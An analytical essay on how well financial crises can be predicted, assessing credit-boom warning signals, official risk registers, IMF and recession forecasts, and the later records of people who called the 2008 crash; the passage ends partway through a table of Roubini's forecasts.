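There were 75 country-years in the business red zone, and a crisis began within three years of 34 of them, or 45.3 percent. In normal times, when neither debt nor prices were growing unusually fast, the figure was about 7 percent. (Across all country-years it was 12 percent, which is the fairer comparison for someone who knows nothing about the country.)

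Both parts of the rule, debt growth and asset prices, matter. When house prices rose fast but household debt growth was in the bottom three-fifths, a crisis followed within three years only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Fast growth in business debt without a boom in share prices was followed by a crisis about 19 percent of the time.

Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser yellow zone, which requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. The table gives their counts and the false-alarm rate calculated from them.

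| Signal | Precision: signal years with a crisis in the next three years | Sensitivity: crises with a signal in the previous three years | False-alarm rate: other years with a signal in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 131 of 1,208 (11%) |
| Household red zone | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 166 of 1,063 (16%) |
| Either red zone | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 262 of 1,231 (21%) |
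| Both red zones | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 30 of 1,040 (3%) |
| Either yellow zone | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 725 of 1,231 (59%) |
| Both yellow zones | 45 of 129 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 228 of 1,040 (22%) |

A government that waited until both sectors were in the red zone would have had few false alarms, but no signal before 37 of the 44 crises. A government that relied on either yellow zone would have been on alert before 41 of the 50 crises, but also in most of the years when no crisis followed. The likelihood ratio for that signal is only 1.4, which makes it very weak evidence of a coming crisis. The ratio is 3.0 for either red zone, 3.7 for the business red zone and 5.5 for both together. Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts, with a ratio of about 21, were much more informative than any of these.

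### Why 45 percent and 13 percent are both right

The precision column is based on a different count from the other two. The last two columns cover years that had a business red zone in the previous three years. A crisis began in 20 of these years and not in the other 131, so a crisis began in 13.2 percent of the 151.

For 45.3 percent of red-zone years, a crisis begins at some time in the next three years, and the figure to compare this with is the 12 percent. The 13.2 percent is the share of years with a red zone in their recent past in which a crisis begins that same year, so it should be compared with the 4 percent of all country-years in which a crisis begins.

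The difference in time span explains only part of the gap, since three years at 13.2 percent each would add up to about 35 percent. The rest arises because red-zone years tend to be consecutive. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and its crisis began in 2008. In the first count, Denmark contributes three successes out of three. In the second, it contributes one out of five, because the years with a recent red zone run from 2006 to 2010 and a crisis began only in 2008.

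The same choice changes the other measures. In *Predictable Financial Crises?*, a talk at the IMF's evaluation office, Greenwood (2024) sorts the business data in the first way. Of the country-years in the red zone, 34 had a crisis in the next three years and 41 did not. Of the others, 117 did and 1,066 did not. Sensitivity falls from 40 percent to 23 percent, or 34 in 151 (this total matches the earlier 151 by coincidence), and the likelihood ratio rises from 3.7 to 6.1. Combining a likelihood ratio from one count with a base rate from the other gives a wrong probability.

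Hanson (2026), in *"Overheating" in Kredit Markets*, slides for a New York Fed symposium, sorts the data on either red zone in the second way and lists 32 true positives and 262 false positives. A reader could easily make this mistake and conclude that 89 percent of red zones are false alarms, when the first count gives 64 percent.

### Early signals and missed crises

When a red zone preceded a crisis, the business signal first appeared an average of 2.9 years ahead and the household signal 3.7 years ahead. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. An official who took the 2002 signal to mean that a crisis was about to begin would have dismissed it as a false alarm by 2004 or 2005.

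Hanson compares the signal to a forest ranger's knowledge that the undergrowth is dry. The ranger can say that the risk of fire is high but can't predict the lightning. Ben Bernanke's account of 2008 fits this comparison. According to Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?*, he said in 2015 that officials had known house prices were very high and risky mortgages were in trouble, but had not expected a run on the financial system.

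Eighteen of the 50 crises began without a red zone in either sector, though nine of those had at least a yellow zone beforehand. Of the other nine, seven came soon after an earlier crisis, such as Japan's in 1997 and 2001 and Portugal's in 2011 and 2014. A rule based on credit booms is unlikely to catch a relapse in a banking system that never recovered, so detecting them requires a different signal.

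Some crises also come from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone and slightly more were in the household one. When Greenwood and colleagues add these shares to their calculation, the estimated probability of a German crisis within three years rises to 37 percent, and one began in 2008.

### What followed the false alarms

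After red zones that led to a crisis, GDP four years later was about 9 to 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, while growth after false alarms was close to normal. Over three years, GDP grew 1.3 percentage points more than usual after false alarms in the business sector and 0.9 points less after those in the household sector, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Greenwood and colleagues take this as a hint that false alarms do little harm, but that seems too generous. The harm comes mostly from how the government responds, and in many of these cases the government presumably did little. Normal growth after an unrestrained boom doesn't show how much harm restraint would have done.

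Their main argument for early action rests on a separate calculation. Financial crises leave countries permanently poorer than they would have been, and studies that allow for this put the total loss at about 150 percent of one year's GDP. Suppose that a forceful step, such as a large increase in the capital that banks must hold, makes a coming crisis 30 percent less severe but lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming. A government should then act on a signal slightly looser than the red zone, which would catch 68 percent of crises and be right about 31 percent of the time. It should do nothing, or almost nothing, only if it thinks the step would make a crisis no more than about 2 percent less severe.

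Nobody has good estimates of the 30 percent or the 1 percent, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge, but the conclusion holds even if both are far off. If governments had acted after every red zone in either sector and lost 2 percent of GDP in each of the 262 years without a crisis, the total loss would have been about five years' GDP. The 32 crises cost about 48 years' GDP, so acting would have paid for itself if it had reduced that damage by about 11 percent. This calculation probably overstates the cost of acting, since one round of restraint would often cover several consecutive false-alarm years.

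Economists disagree more about which tool to use than about the principle. Jeremy Stein, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, has argued that central banks should take credit booms into account when they set interest rates, while the Swedish economist Lars Svensson opposes raising rates to restrain them. The question of how likely a disaster must be before anyone should act also applies outside banking.

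### Thresholds that nobody knew at the time

The red-zone thresholds come from the full sample up to 2016, so a central banker in 1985 could not have used them. When Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the thresholds for each year from earlier data alone, the signal weakened but most of it remained. The business red zone then raised the probability of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and the household red zone raised it by 24 points instead of 30.

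They also ended the analysis in 2000 to keep the 2008 crisis from influencing the result. With the same thresholds, the business signal was about as strong as before and the household signal was stronger. Thresholds based only on data from before 2000 gave weaker results. The debt threshold for businesses would have been 6.7 points of GDP instead of 9, so an economist using this method in 2000 would have flagged milder booms.

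A more awkward problem is that economists wrote this rule after 2008, knowing that a boom in mortgages and house prices had ended badly. Greenwood and colleagues get similar results with other cut-offs, and they reply that Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger were already describing cycles of borrowing and collapse in the 1970s. This is a fair answer, but it can't fully rule out hindsight, because there were many theories of crises in the 1970s and we remember the one that fits.

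The signal's record also depends on when it is checked. Just before 2008, the household signal looked weaker than usual because many countries had been in the red zone for years without a crisis. In 2006, nobody could have distinguished it from a useless signal using the recent record alone.

### Disputes over when a crisis happened

Historians of banking don't agree on which crises to count. Baron, Verner and Xiong date British crises to 1973, 1991 and 2008, while Jordà, Schularick and Taylor date them to 1974, 1991 and 2007. Reinhart and Rogoff count two more, in 1984 and 1995. The lists also differ on whether the European troubles of 2008 and of 2010 to 2011 were one crisis or two. In the 858 country-years that all three lists cover, a crisis begins in 3.5 percent of years according to Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2.8 percent according to Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, and 3.0 percent according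 to Reinhart and Rogoff.

Moving a crisis date by one year can put a signal on the wrong side of the crisis. Debt and prices are seldom booming when a second crisis comes soon after the first, so the second usually counts as a miss, and a list that joins the two makes the signal look better. When Greenwood and colleagues repeated their analysis with the other two lists, the results were broadly similar. This is reassuring, but the lists are not independent, since their compilers largely drew on the same histories of bank runs and rescues.

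De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2014), in *Issues in Identifying Economic Crises*, argue that economists have no agreed definition of a crisis and tend to adjust their idea of one to fit the latest episode. Many definitions rest on a threshold, such as 20 percent annual inflation for an inflation crisis, and nobody can say why it should be 20 rather than 19 or 21. Schularick and Taylor drew up a list of banking crises by one definition and then asked experts on each country to confirm it. De Scheemaekere and colleagues object that a clear definition would have made the experts unnecessary.

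The same complaint applies to the 30 percent fall in bank shares, but anyone can look that number up, and it had to coincide with reports of bank failures. De Scheemaekere and colleagues conclude that estimating the probability of a crisis is pointless until economists define crises properly. That is too strong, because the same signal would be unlikely to work on three different lists if the categories were hopelessly muddled.

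### Fifty crises in a few waves

The sample contains 1,281 country-years but far fewer separate events. Business red zones came mostly in three waves (1983 to 1989, 1997 to 1999 and 2004 to 2007) and household red zones in two (1984 to 1989 and 1999 to 2007). Neighbouring countries often shared a boom, and a boom usually lasts several years, so one good or bad outcome appears in the count many times.

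Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. In one test, the estimated effect of the business red zone is 5.6 times its standard error if every country-year counts as a separate case, and 3.1 times after the correction. That is still strong evidence that the signal has some predictive value, but weaker evidence that the probability is 45 percent and not, say, 30.

The most impressive figure, 15 out of 19 when both sectors were in the red zone, is the least reliable because eight of those 19 country-years come from three booms, in Japan in 1988 and 1989 and in Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007.

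The household result also may not carry over to developing countries. Being in the household red zone raised the probability of a crisis by 30 percentage points in developed countries but by only 2 in developing ones, though the 2-point figure rests on 106 country-years. The business red zone predicted crises about equally well in both groups.

### Crises that somebody prevented

If a country enters the red zone and no crisis follows, the warning counts as a false alarm, even when the central bank's reaction may have prevented the crisis. De Scheemaekere and colleagues criticize studies of this kind for leaving out averted crises, and compare them to medical research that ignores people who stayed healthy. Researchers may learn as much from a country that nearly had a crisis as from one that did.

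Some of the 41 business red-zone years without a crisis may have been averted crises rather than false alarms. If good policy prevented a crisis in ten of them, the signal would have correctly indicated danger in 44 of 75 years, or 59 percent. Nobody seems to have examined the 41 years to find out.

The number is probably small, since most countries adopted tools for restraining credit booms only after 2008. Some central banks had raised interest rates during earlier booms, but usually because of inflation. The problem will be worse in future tests. Greenwood acknowledges that banks now have to hold more capital and that successful prevention would make crises look less predictable in the data, which would gradually weaken the evidence for his advice.

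### After 2016

Greenwood and colleagues first issued their paper in 2020, so only later years can test the rule on data that could not have influenced it. Nobody seems to have published a full score for those years yet, and producing one would be hard. When GDP collapsed in 2020, debt rose as a share of GDP even where nobody was borrowing more, which could have triggered the debt half of the signal without a boom. Scoring the rule would also require deciding whether the American bank failures of spring 2023 were a systemic crisis.

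Economists have tried to improve on simple thresholds with machine learning. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) used data on 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2016, including 90 crises, to predict crises one or two years ahead. They set each method to catch 80 percent of crises in data it had not been trained on. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had a false-alarm rate of 31 percent, compared with 18 percent for the best machine-learning method, which combines hundreds of decision trees.

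Their definition of this figure could also describe the false-alarm ratio, but the figure must be the false-alarm rate, because a ratio of 18 percent would make the method almost perfect. If about 7 percent of the years came one or two years before a crisis (two years for each of the 90 crises), roughly one alarm in four from the better method would be right, compared with one in six from the older one.

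Bluwstein and colleagues agree that rapid credit growth is dangerous, but they find that asset prices matter less than in the red-zone study. Their other main predictor is the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Crisis risk is higher when short-term rates equal or exceed long-term rates, especially if both are low and credit is growing fast. The two studies cover different periods and countries, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a government would sometimes be on alert if it followed one and not if it followed the other.

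The gain from machine learning is also uncertain. Bluwstein and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which logistic regression consistently did better than the newer methods on quarterly data since 1970. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026) reviews 47 studies of this kind from 2008 to 2025. Many of them presumably used the same few dozen crises, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among 47 independent studies.

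### The signals in 2026

At the New York Fed in April 2026, Hanson gave a mixed reading for the United States. Total credit was not growing unusually fast, so the debt half of the signal was absent. But investors were accepting very little extra interest for lending to risky companies. Bonds with a low "B" rating yielded 3.6 percentage points more than government bonds, and the only other time in 30 years that the gap had been so small was from 2004 to 2006. Hanson said that "some indicators are flashing orange". He thought the risk of a systemic crisis was remote, but that ordinary trouble in credit markets was becoming more likely.

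His main worry was private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. He noted that new forms of lending have often gone badly wrong before lenders learned to use them, and listed commercial mortgages in the 1920s, loans of oil money in the 1970s, high-yield bonds in the 1980s and mortgage securities in the 2000s. He left open whether this was a real pattern or selective memory.

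The IMF also called risks to global financial stability elevated that month, but largely because of possible triggers such as the war in the Middle East and the jump in energy prices that came with it. In June, *For warning signs of the next global financial crisis* (Tran, 2026) described a report in which the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and academics, argues that the danger has moved from banks to funds, insurers and other lenders outside the banking rules.

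If so, both the list of crises and the measure of overheating may need revision. Baron, Verner and Xiong's list is based on what happens to banks, so it might not include a collapse of private lenders that spared the banks. Hanson has long treated the high-yield bond market as the best indicator of overheating. He now doubts that it still works, because the riskiest borrowers have moved to private lenders and the remaining bonds are of better quality than before.

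## Warnings on file before the outcome: official bodies and risk registers

Economists worked out the credit-boom signal years after most of the crises it is meant to predict. Official bodies publish dated forecasts, formal alerts and lists of risks, so nobody can later quietly drop the entries that came to nothing or add a disaster that everyone missed. A ranked list also records some correct decisions not to warn, which are missing elsewhere, because it includes risks that experts placed near the bottom and that never happened.

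### The Global Risks lists

The best-known list comes from the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Its *Global Risks 2007* came out in January 2007, some months before the mortgage crisis spread to the banks. It covered 23 risks over the next ten years. For each one, experts estimated the damage and the likelihood, in bands from below 1 percent to above 20 percent. A collapse in asset prices ranked first by impact and fifth by likelihood. The experts noted that real house prices had doubled in ten years in most rich countries, and many of them feared a major correction.

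The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) reprints the top five risks for every year since 2007. The likelihood rankings for 2007 to 2016 contain 50 entries. By a rough sorting, 25 were conditions that already existed, such as chronic disease, corruption and income inequality, and eight were things that happen somewhere every year, such as floods and cyberattacks. These 33 were almost certain to come true, so they are no evidence of foresight. The other 17 were things that might not have happened.

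| Risk in the top five by likelihood | Lists | The following ten years | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-price collapse | 2007, 2008, 2009 | Share and house prices fell across much of the world | Hit |
| Asset-price collapse | 2010 | No worldwide collapse until the pandemic crash of early 2020, just after the deadline | False alarm |
| Oil price shock | 2007, 2008 | Oil rose from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008 | Hit |
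| Fiscal crises | 2010 | Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed rescue loans | Hit |
| War between states | 2015, 2016 | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Hit |
| Collapse of a state | 2015 | The Afghan government fell in 2021 | Hit |
| Chinese hard landing, or growth below 6 percent | 2007, 2009, 2010 | Official growth stayed at about 6 percent or more until 2020 | False alarm |
| Breakdown of critical information infrastructure | 2007 | No breakdown on a global scale | False alarm |
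| Retreat from globalisation in emerging economies | 2009 | No agreed threshold | Too vague |
| Water supply crises | 2012, 2013 | No agreed threshold | Too vague |

That makes nine hits and five false alarms, or 64 percent right, excluding the three vague entries. But several of the hits were late warnings. By January 2008 American house prices were already falling and the country was in recession, and Russia had seized Crimea before the 2015 list came out. The 2007 list is the fairest test. Its warnings about asset prices and oil were hits, while those about China and the information breakdown were false alarms. Two out of four is respectable, since the top band meant only a chance above 20 percent.

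People close to the lists have judged them more generously. Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* counts the Chinese slowdown as a success for the lists because growth had fallen to less than half of its 2007 rate of 14 percent. But growth was still close to 7 percent, above the threshold of 6. The article also counts data breaches as confirmation of the warning about a breakdown of information infrastructure, although data can be stolen without the infrastructure breaking down. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015) is more candid about China and acknowledges that the slowdown had not been as severe as feared. It says the lists were never meant to predict the future, but ends by calling the expert consensus an "uncanny canary in the coalmine".

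At least one risk on a long list will nearly always occur. If 23 independent risks each have a 10 percent chance over ten years, the chance that at least one occurs is 91 percent. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* listed 36 risks, and the 2013 edition listed 50. Events can also count as "global" risks without being global, which makes a match more likely. *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (2019), which tries to detect such risks in the news, notes that most of the events are local and have regional effects.

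Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) attempted a fuller check in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*. They searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each of the 50 risks on the 2013 list was under way in each month from 2000 to 2012. They then used the experts' likelihood scores to model how one risk sets off another. The model fitted the record better with these links than without them. This is some evidence about how risks spread but little evidence of foresight, because the experts gave their scores after the events. In the model, the risk most often under way was severe income inequality, again a condition rather than an event.

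### Pandemics before 2020

In the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, pandemics ranked fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, then dropped out of the top five. Infectious disease returned at second in January 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Through 2020 it never reached the top five by likelihood. The January 2020 report, published when the new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan, ranked infectious disease tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. A year later it ranked first by impact, and 58 percent of respondents expected it to become a critical threat within two years.

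The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) opens with a reminder that the 2006 edition had "sounded the alarm" about a lethal flu that global travel would spread. The 2006 edition did give this warning, but its ten-year period ended in 2016, and the pandemic in those years, H1N1 in 2009, was mild. The 2015 entry has a better claim to be counted as correct, since COVID-19 came within its ten years.

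The World Economic Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) says that 2020 showed the catastrophic effects of ignoring risks such as pandemics. Respondents to the Forum's own survey were among those who had come to pay less attention to pandemics. In *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, Knutson (2020) reports an explanation that Børge Brende, the Forum's president, gave in March 2020. He said people feel most threatened by what is close to them, so climate crowded out disease after Ebola faded. Other rankings fit this explanation, since asset prices came first by likelihood only once they were falling, and the cost of living topped the two-year list in 2023, after inflation had surged.

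Some events never ranked high. The World Economic Forum has acknowledged in an article that nobody at Davos in January 2014 predicted the rise of Islamic State, the Ebola epidemic, the crisis in Ukraine or the protests in Hong Kong, all of which happened that year.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government published its first National Risk Register, a public version of a classified assessment, in August 2008. Pandemic flu had the highest impact rating of any risk on it. Under the register's planning figures, up to half the population might fall ill and between 50,000 and 750,000 people might die. More than 200,000 people in Britain have since died with COVID-19 on their death certificates.

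On those numbers the register did very well, but COVID-19 was not flu. The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, modelled on SARS, and the 2017 edition gave an estimate of up to about 100 deaths from such an outbreak. Officials had therefore stockpiled flu drugs and planned for a disease that nobody could contain, and had paid little attention to mass testing or contact tracing. The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one. The flu entry should count as a hit for the size of the harm, but it was a poorer guide to what to buy and rehearse because it described a different disease.

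The register also had a clear miss when its second edition, published in March 2010, left out volcanic ash. In April an Icelandic eruption closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days, and officials added volcanoes in 2012. The first edition, published a month before Lehman Brothers failed, left out a banking collapse because the register was designed to cover accidents, natural hazards and attacks. A minister who treats the register as a complete list of national dangers will mistake an omission of that kind for a forecast that nothing will happen.

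### The IMF before 2008

The International Monetary Fund had a duty to look for financial danger, but it gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007, according to *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by its Independent Evaluation Office. The Fund's main message was optimistic, and its economists largely endorsed the policies and financial practices of the United States and Britain. In 2007 they described Iceland's prospects as enviable, although the assets of its banks had grown to many times the size of the economy.

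Some staff saw parts of the problem. The Fund's report on financial stability mentioned several of the risks that later materialised, but only in general terms, without estimating their size, and alongside an optimistic overall outlook. Raghuram Rajan was the Fund's chief economist when he gave his warning at Jackson Hole in 2005, but it had little effect on what the Fund published.

The evaluators blame groupthink and a widespread belief that a big crisis in a rich country was unlikely. They also say that staff had little incentive to contradict their superiors and that departments did not share what they knew. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, the Fund had set up a regular exercise to spot vulnerable countries, but it left out the advanced economies and so could not have flagged the United States. Political pressure may have played some part, since the countries that most needed criticism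 were also the Fund's largest shareholders.

Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, accepted most of the evaluation's findings and admitted that the Fund had not warned "in a sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way" (IMF 2011). Like other inquiries that start from a disaster, the evaluation is better evidence about why the warnings were weak than about how clear the danger was.

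### Recession forecasts

Economists forecast growth for the same countries every year, so we can fill every cell of the two-by-two table. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the average private forecast for 63 countries with actual growth between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a fall in a country's GDP over a calendar year, and counted 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. The precision and likelihood ratios below are calculated from their counts.

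| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False forecasts (of 1,153 other years) | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 4.7 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 5.9 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 23 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 27 |

Forecasters missed 97 percent of recessions a year ahead. They foresaw only five, all from the Great Recession onwards, and missed all 70 before it. Their rare recession forecasts were somewhat informative, with a likelihood ratio close to that of a credit boom in both businesses and households. But when economists forecast growth in April, a recession followed the next year 11.4 percent of the time, barely below the 11.7 percent for all years.

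Forecasters had a similar record in an earlier period. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* describes a count that Loungani published in 2001, also for 63 countries, in which he concluded that the record of failure was "virtually unblemished". Official forecasters did no better. The IMF foresaw six of the 153 recessions a year ahead and made 14 false forecasts. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a broader tally by the economist Andrew Brigden, who found that even by the spring of the year in which slumps occurred, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of them. His figure is lower than the IMF's result in the smaller sample, presumably because he included many small economies with poor statistics. Like the banking crises, the 153 recessions are far from independent. Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* counts nearly 50 countries in recession in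 2009 alone.

An and colleagues consider two explanations for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, or they may lack the incentive to predict one, because a wrong call could hurt their reputation more than a right one would help it. An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because forecasters also miss strong booms, where they would have less to fear. But they also allow that forecasters may simply be reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. In recession years economists cut their forecasts in small steps, and the forecasts match the actual outcome only when the year is nearly over.

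In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63 percent on average, mainly because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. The Fed kept raising them until July 2023, and the economy still grew by nearly 3 percent that year. Nobody averted a recession by heeding the forecast, so it was a false alarm, though events given a 63 percent chance should fail to happen more than a third of the time.

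It would not count as a false forecast under An and colleagues' rule, because the average forecast of growth for the whole of 2023 stayed slightly above zero. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* uses a different rule for American forecasts and finds eight that matched a recession and two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022. That is a precision of 80 percent, but those eight usually came after the recession had started.

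### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The board can issue formal warnings and decides case by case whether to publish them, so the published warnings may not be the full set.

In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board warned eight countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, that house prices and household debt had left them vulnerable in the medium term. In September 2019 it warned five more, among them Germany and France, and told six of the original eight to do more. House prices kept climbing until 2022. When interest rates rose, prices fell by more than a tenth in Sweden, Germany and Luxembourg, but borrowers kept paying their mortgages and no banking crisis followed in any of the 13 countries.

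These warnings are hard to classify as right or wrong. The price falls match part of what the board described, and several governments had tightened their lending rules in the meantime, which may have limited the damage, though there is no good estimate of how much. The board set no deadline, so the fifteen-year limit applied earlier to prominent warnings would keep the 2016 warnings open until 2031. They are undecided, but the evidence so far leans towards a false alarm about banks.

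On 22 September 2022 the European Systemic Risk Board (2022) adopted its first general warning, covering the whole EU. It feared that the energy shock, inflation and falling asset prices would hit at the same time. *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022), a notice from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, summarises the request as preserving or enhancing the resilience of the financial sector, and gives no size or date. The board published the warning a week later. Naked Capitalism's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues First Ever "General Warning"* (2022) points out that this was a day after the Bank of England had stepped in to rescue heavily indebted investment funds, so at least one of the dangers was already public.

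Energy prices then fell, and the EU economy grew slightly in 2023. Europe's worst banking failure was Credit Suisse, in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. As worded, the warning is undecided, though it would be a false alarm if it referred to the following winter.

### Technology shares and private credit, 2025 and 2026

Official warnings about the current boom in AI shares began to cluster in October 2025. On 8 October the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said the same day that valuations were heading towards those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In December the Bank of England repeated the concern and began a stress test of private markets.

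The warnings about private credit followed the bankruptcies of two American companies in September 2025, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor. In October, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that it was an open question whether these were isolated cases or a sign of something larger. He saw similarities to how banks had sliced up and resold mortgages before 2008. The IMF issued a more general warning about financial stability in April 2026.

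No systemic crisis had followed by early December 2026, but none of these officials gave a deadline, so the warnings are all still undecided. Different events would confirm them. A fall of a third in technology shares would match the October warning even if every bank survived, while the private credit worry is about losses spreading from lender to lender.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), by contrast, respondents ranked the bursting of an asset bubble 30th of 33 risks over ten years, and inflation 32nd. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) notes that economic risks had been missing from the short-term top ten for two years. If a crash comes before 2035, the 2025 ranking will count as a miss.

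### What an official body gains and loses by warning

A warning from someone in authority can cause the harm it describes. In June 2008 the American senator Charles Schumer published his doubts about whether IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, could survive. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 working days, and regulators closed the bank in July. IndyMac's supervisor blamed Schumer, although bad loans had already brought the bank close to failure. A simple count of correct warnings would include this one, even though the warning caused part of the harm.

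Fear of this effect gives officials a respectable reason to keep quiet or speak vaguely. EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* reports that officials received such a caution before even the very general statement of 2022. The Treasury objected on similar grounds to Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives in 1998. The reason is strongest when a warning names one bank, because depositors can withdraw their money the same afternoon. It is much weaker for slow dangers such as household debt or a lack of hospital equipment, where people have time to act and no single bank to pull their money from.

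Vagueness also protects officials, as it protected the signers of the 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) states that it "does not offer predictions", though the Forum took credit in earlier editions for foreseeing the financial crisis and the pandemic. But officials may also be tempted to sound urgent. A columnist in Daily Maverick (2024) found the urgency of that year's report slightly overdone, of a kind that might focus minds just before a meeting of world leaders.

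Official bodies can make their warnings easier to check by attaching probabilities to them, which takes fairly little effort. Since 2023, Britain's risk register has given each of its about 89 risks a probability band, such as 5 to 25 percent for a pandemic. The bands cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks. After a few editions, anyone can check whether the risks in the 5 to 25 percent band came about roughly that often. None of this requires officials to name a bank.

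## The later records of people who called a crisis

Official risk lists include warnings that came to nothing, but few people publish a list of their failed forecasts. After the crash of 2008, reporters searched old speeches and newsletters for anyone who had predicted it. In an essay on the public radio station WBAA (2012), a journalist recalls interviewing the Marxist economist Richard Wolff days before Lehman Brothers collapsed. Wolff said that the end of the housing bubble would lead to a far deeper crisis than anyone understood, and the journalist didn't bother to ask other economists about it.

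People who had been right became famous, and their next warnings got much more attention. Whether those warnings deserved it depends on how many other forecasts the same people had made. In An and colleagues' data, about 11.7 percent of country-years were recessions. At that rate, someone who forecast a recession every year for ten years would have a 71 percent chance of being right at least once, if the years were independent.

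### Bezemer's twelve analysts

In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), the economist Dirk Bezemer tried to separate insight from luck among people who had warned of the 2008 crisis. He recognised that someone who always predicts a crisis will eventually be right, and that with enough commentators somebody will have predicted almost anything. He therefore included only analysts who had explained their reasoning, predicted a fall in house prices and shown how it would cause a recession, published the forecast themselves, and given some indication of timing.

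Twelve people met Bezemer's criteria, including the economists Wynne Godley, Robert Shiller and Nouriel Roubini, the stockbroker Peter Schiff, the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, and a Danish professor and his student. Bezemer argues that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas these twelve shared an approach he calls flow-of-funds accounting.

A flow-of-funds model treats the economy as a set of linked balance sheets for households, companies, government and banks. Every payment has a source and a destination, and one group's financial wealth is another's debt. If banks lend more than producers and shoppers need, the extra money goes into houses and shares. Prices rise, owners borrow more against them, and interest payments take a growing share of income. Spending then depends on new borrowing, so it can fall even if debt is still growing, but more slowly. In 2006,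 Godley forecast that a small slowdown in household debt growth would be enough to cause a long slump before 2010.

Bezemer contrasts this with a standard American forecasting model of roughly 600 variables, none of which measured household or company debt. In a *Financial Times* article, *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* (2009), he says that official models missed the crisis "by design". That seems fair, since economists can't use a model that leaves out debt to forecast a debt crisis.

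His answer to the stopped clock is less convincing. People who share a theory can also share a permanent pessimism, and twelve warnings based on the same reasoning are worth less than twelve independent ones. Nor was the theory as common as he suggests. Only Godley, Michael Hudson and Steve Keen presented explicit accounting models. Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the Austrian school, which stresses saving and distrusts easy credit, and the British writer Fred Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices. (Harrison's rule points to another slump around 2026, which at least makes it possible to check.)

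Bezemer also applied the timing criterion unevenly. He excluded Raghuram Rajan, whose 2005 warning was among the best, because Rajan gave no date. But he included Schiff, who said only that he saw a financial crisis coming, and Richebächer, who wrote in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future".

The most serious gap is that Bezemer did not look for people who used the same models and warned wrongly, or for the twelve analysts' other forecasts. Keen's record shows why this matters. In December 2006 he wrote that Australia would be in recession long before it reversed the rise in its debt, and might already be in one. In June 2009 Bezemer cited official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink that year. It grew instead, and Australia had no recession until the pandemic. By 2010 Keen had also lost a bet that Australian house prices would fall sharply.

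The theory may still be right. Greenwood and colleagues' study of credit booms supports the view that fast-growing debt is dangerous. It is better evidence than the twelve successes because it includes the booms that ended without a crisis.

### Roubini and Schiff before and after 2008

Roubini and Schiff became the best known of the twelve, and people have argued about them enough that many of their dated forecasts are on record.

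| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini, 2005 | American house prices fall at least 30% in three years, after inflation | They fell that far, but it took about six years |
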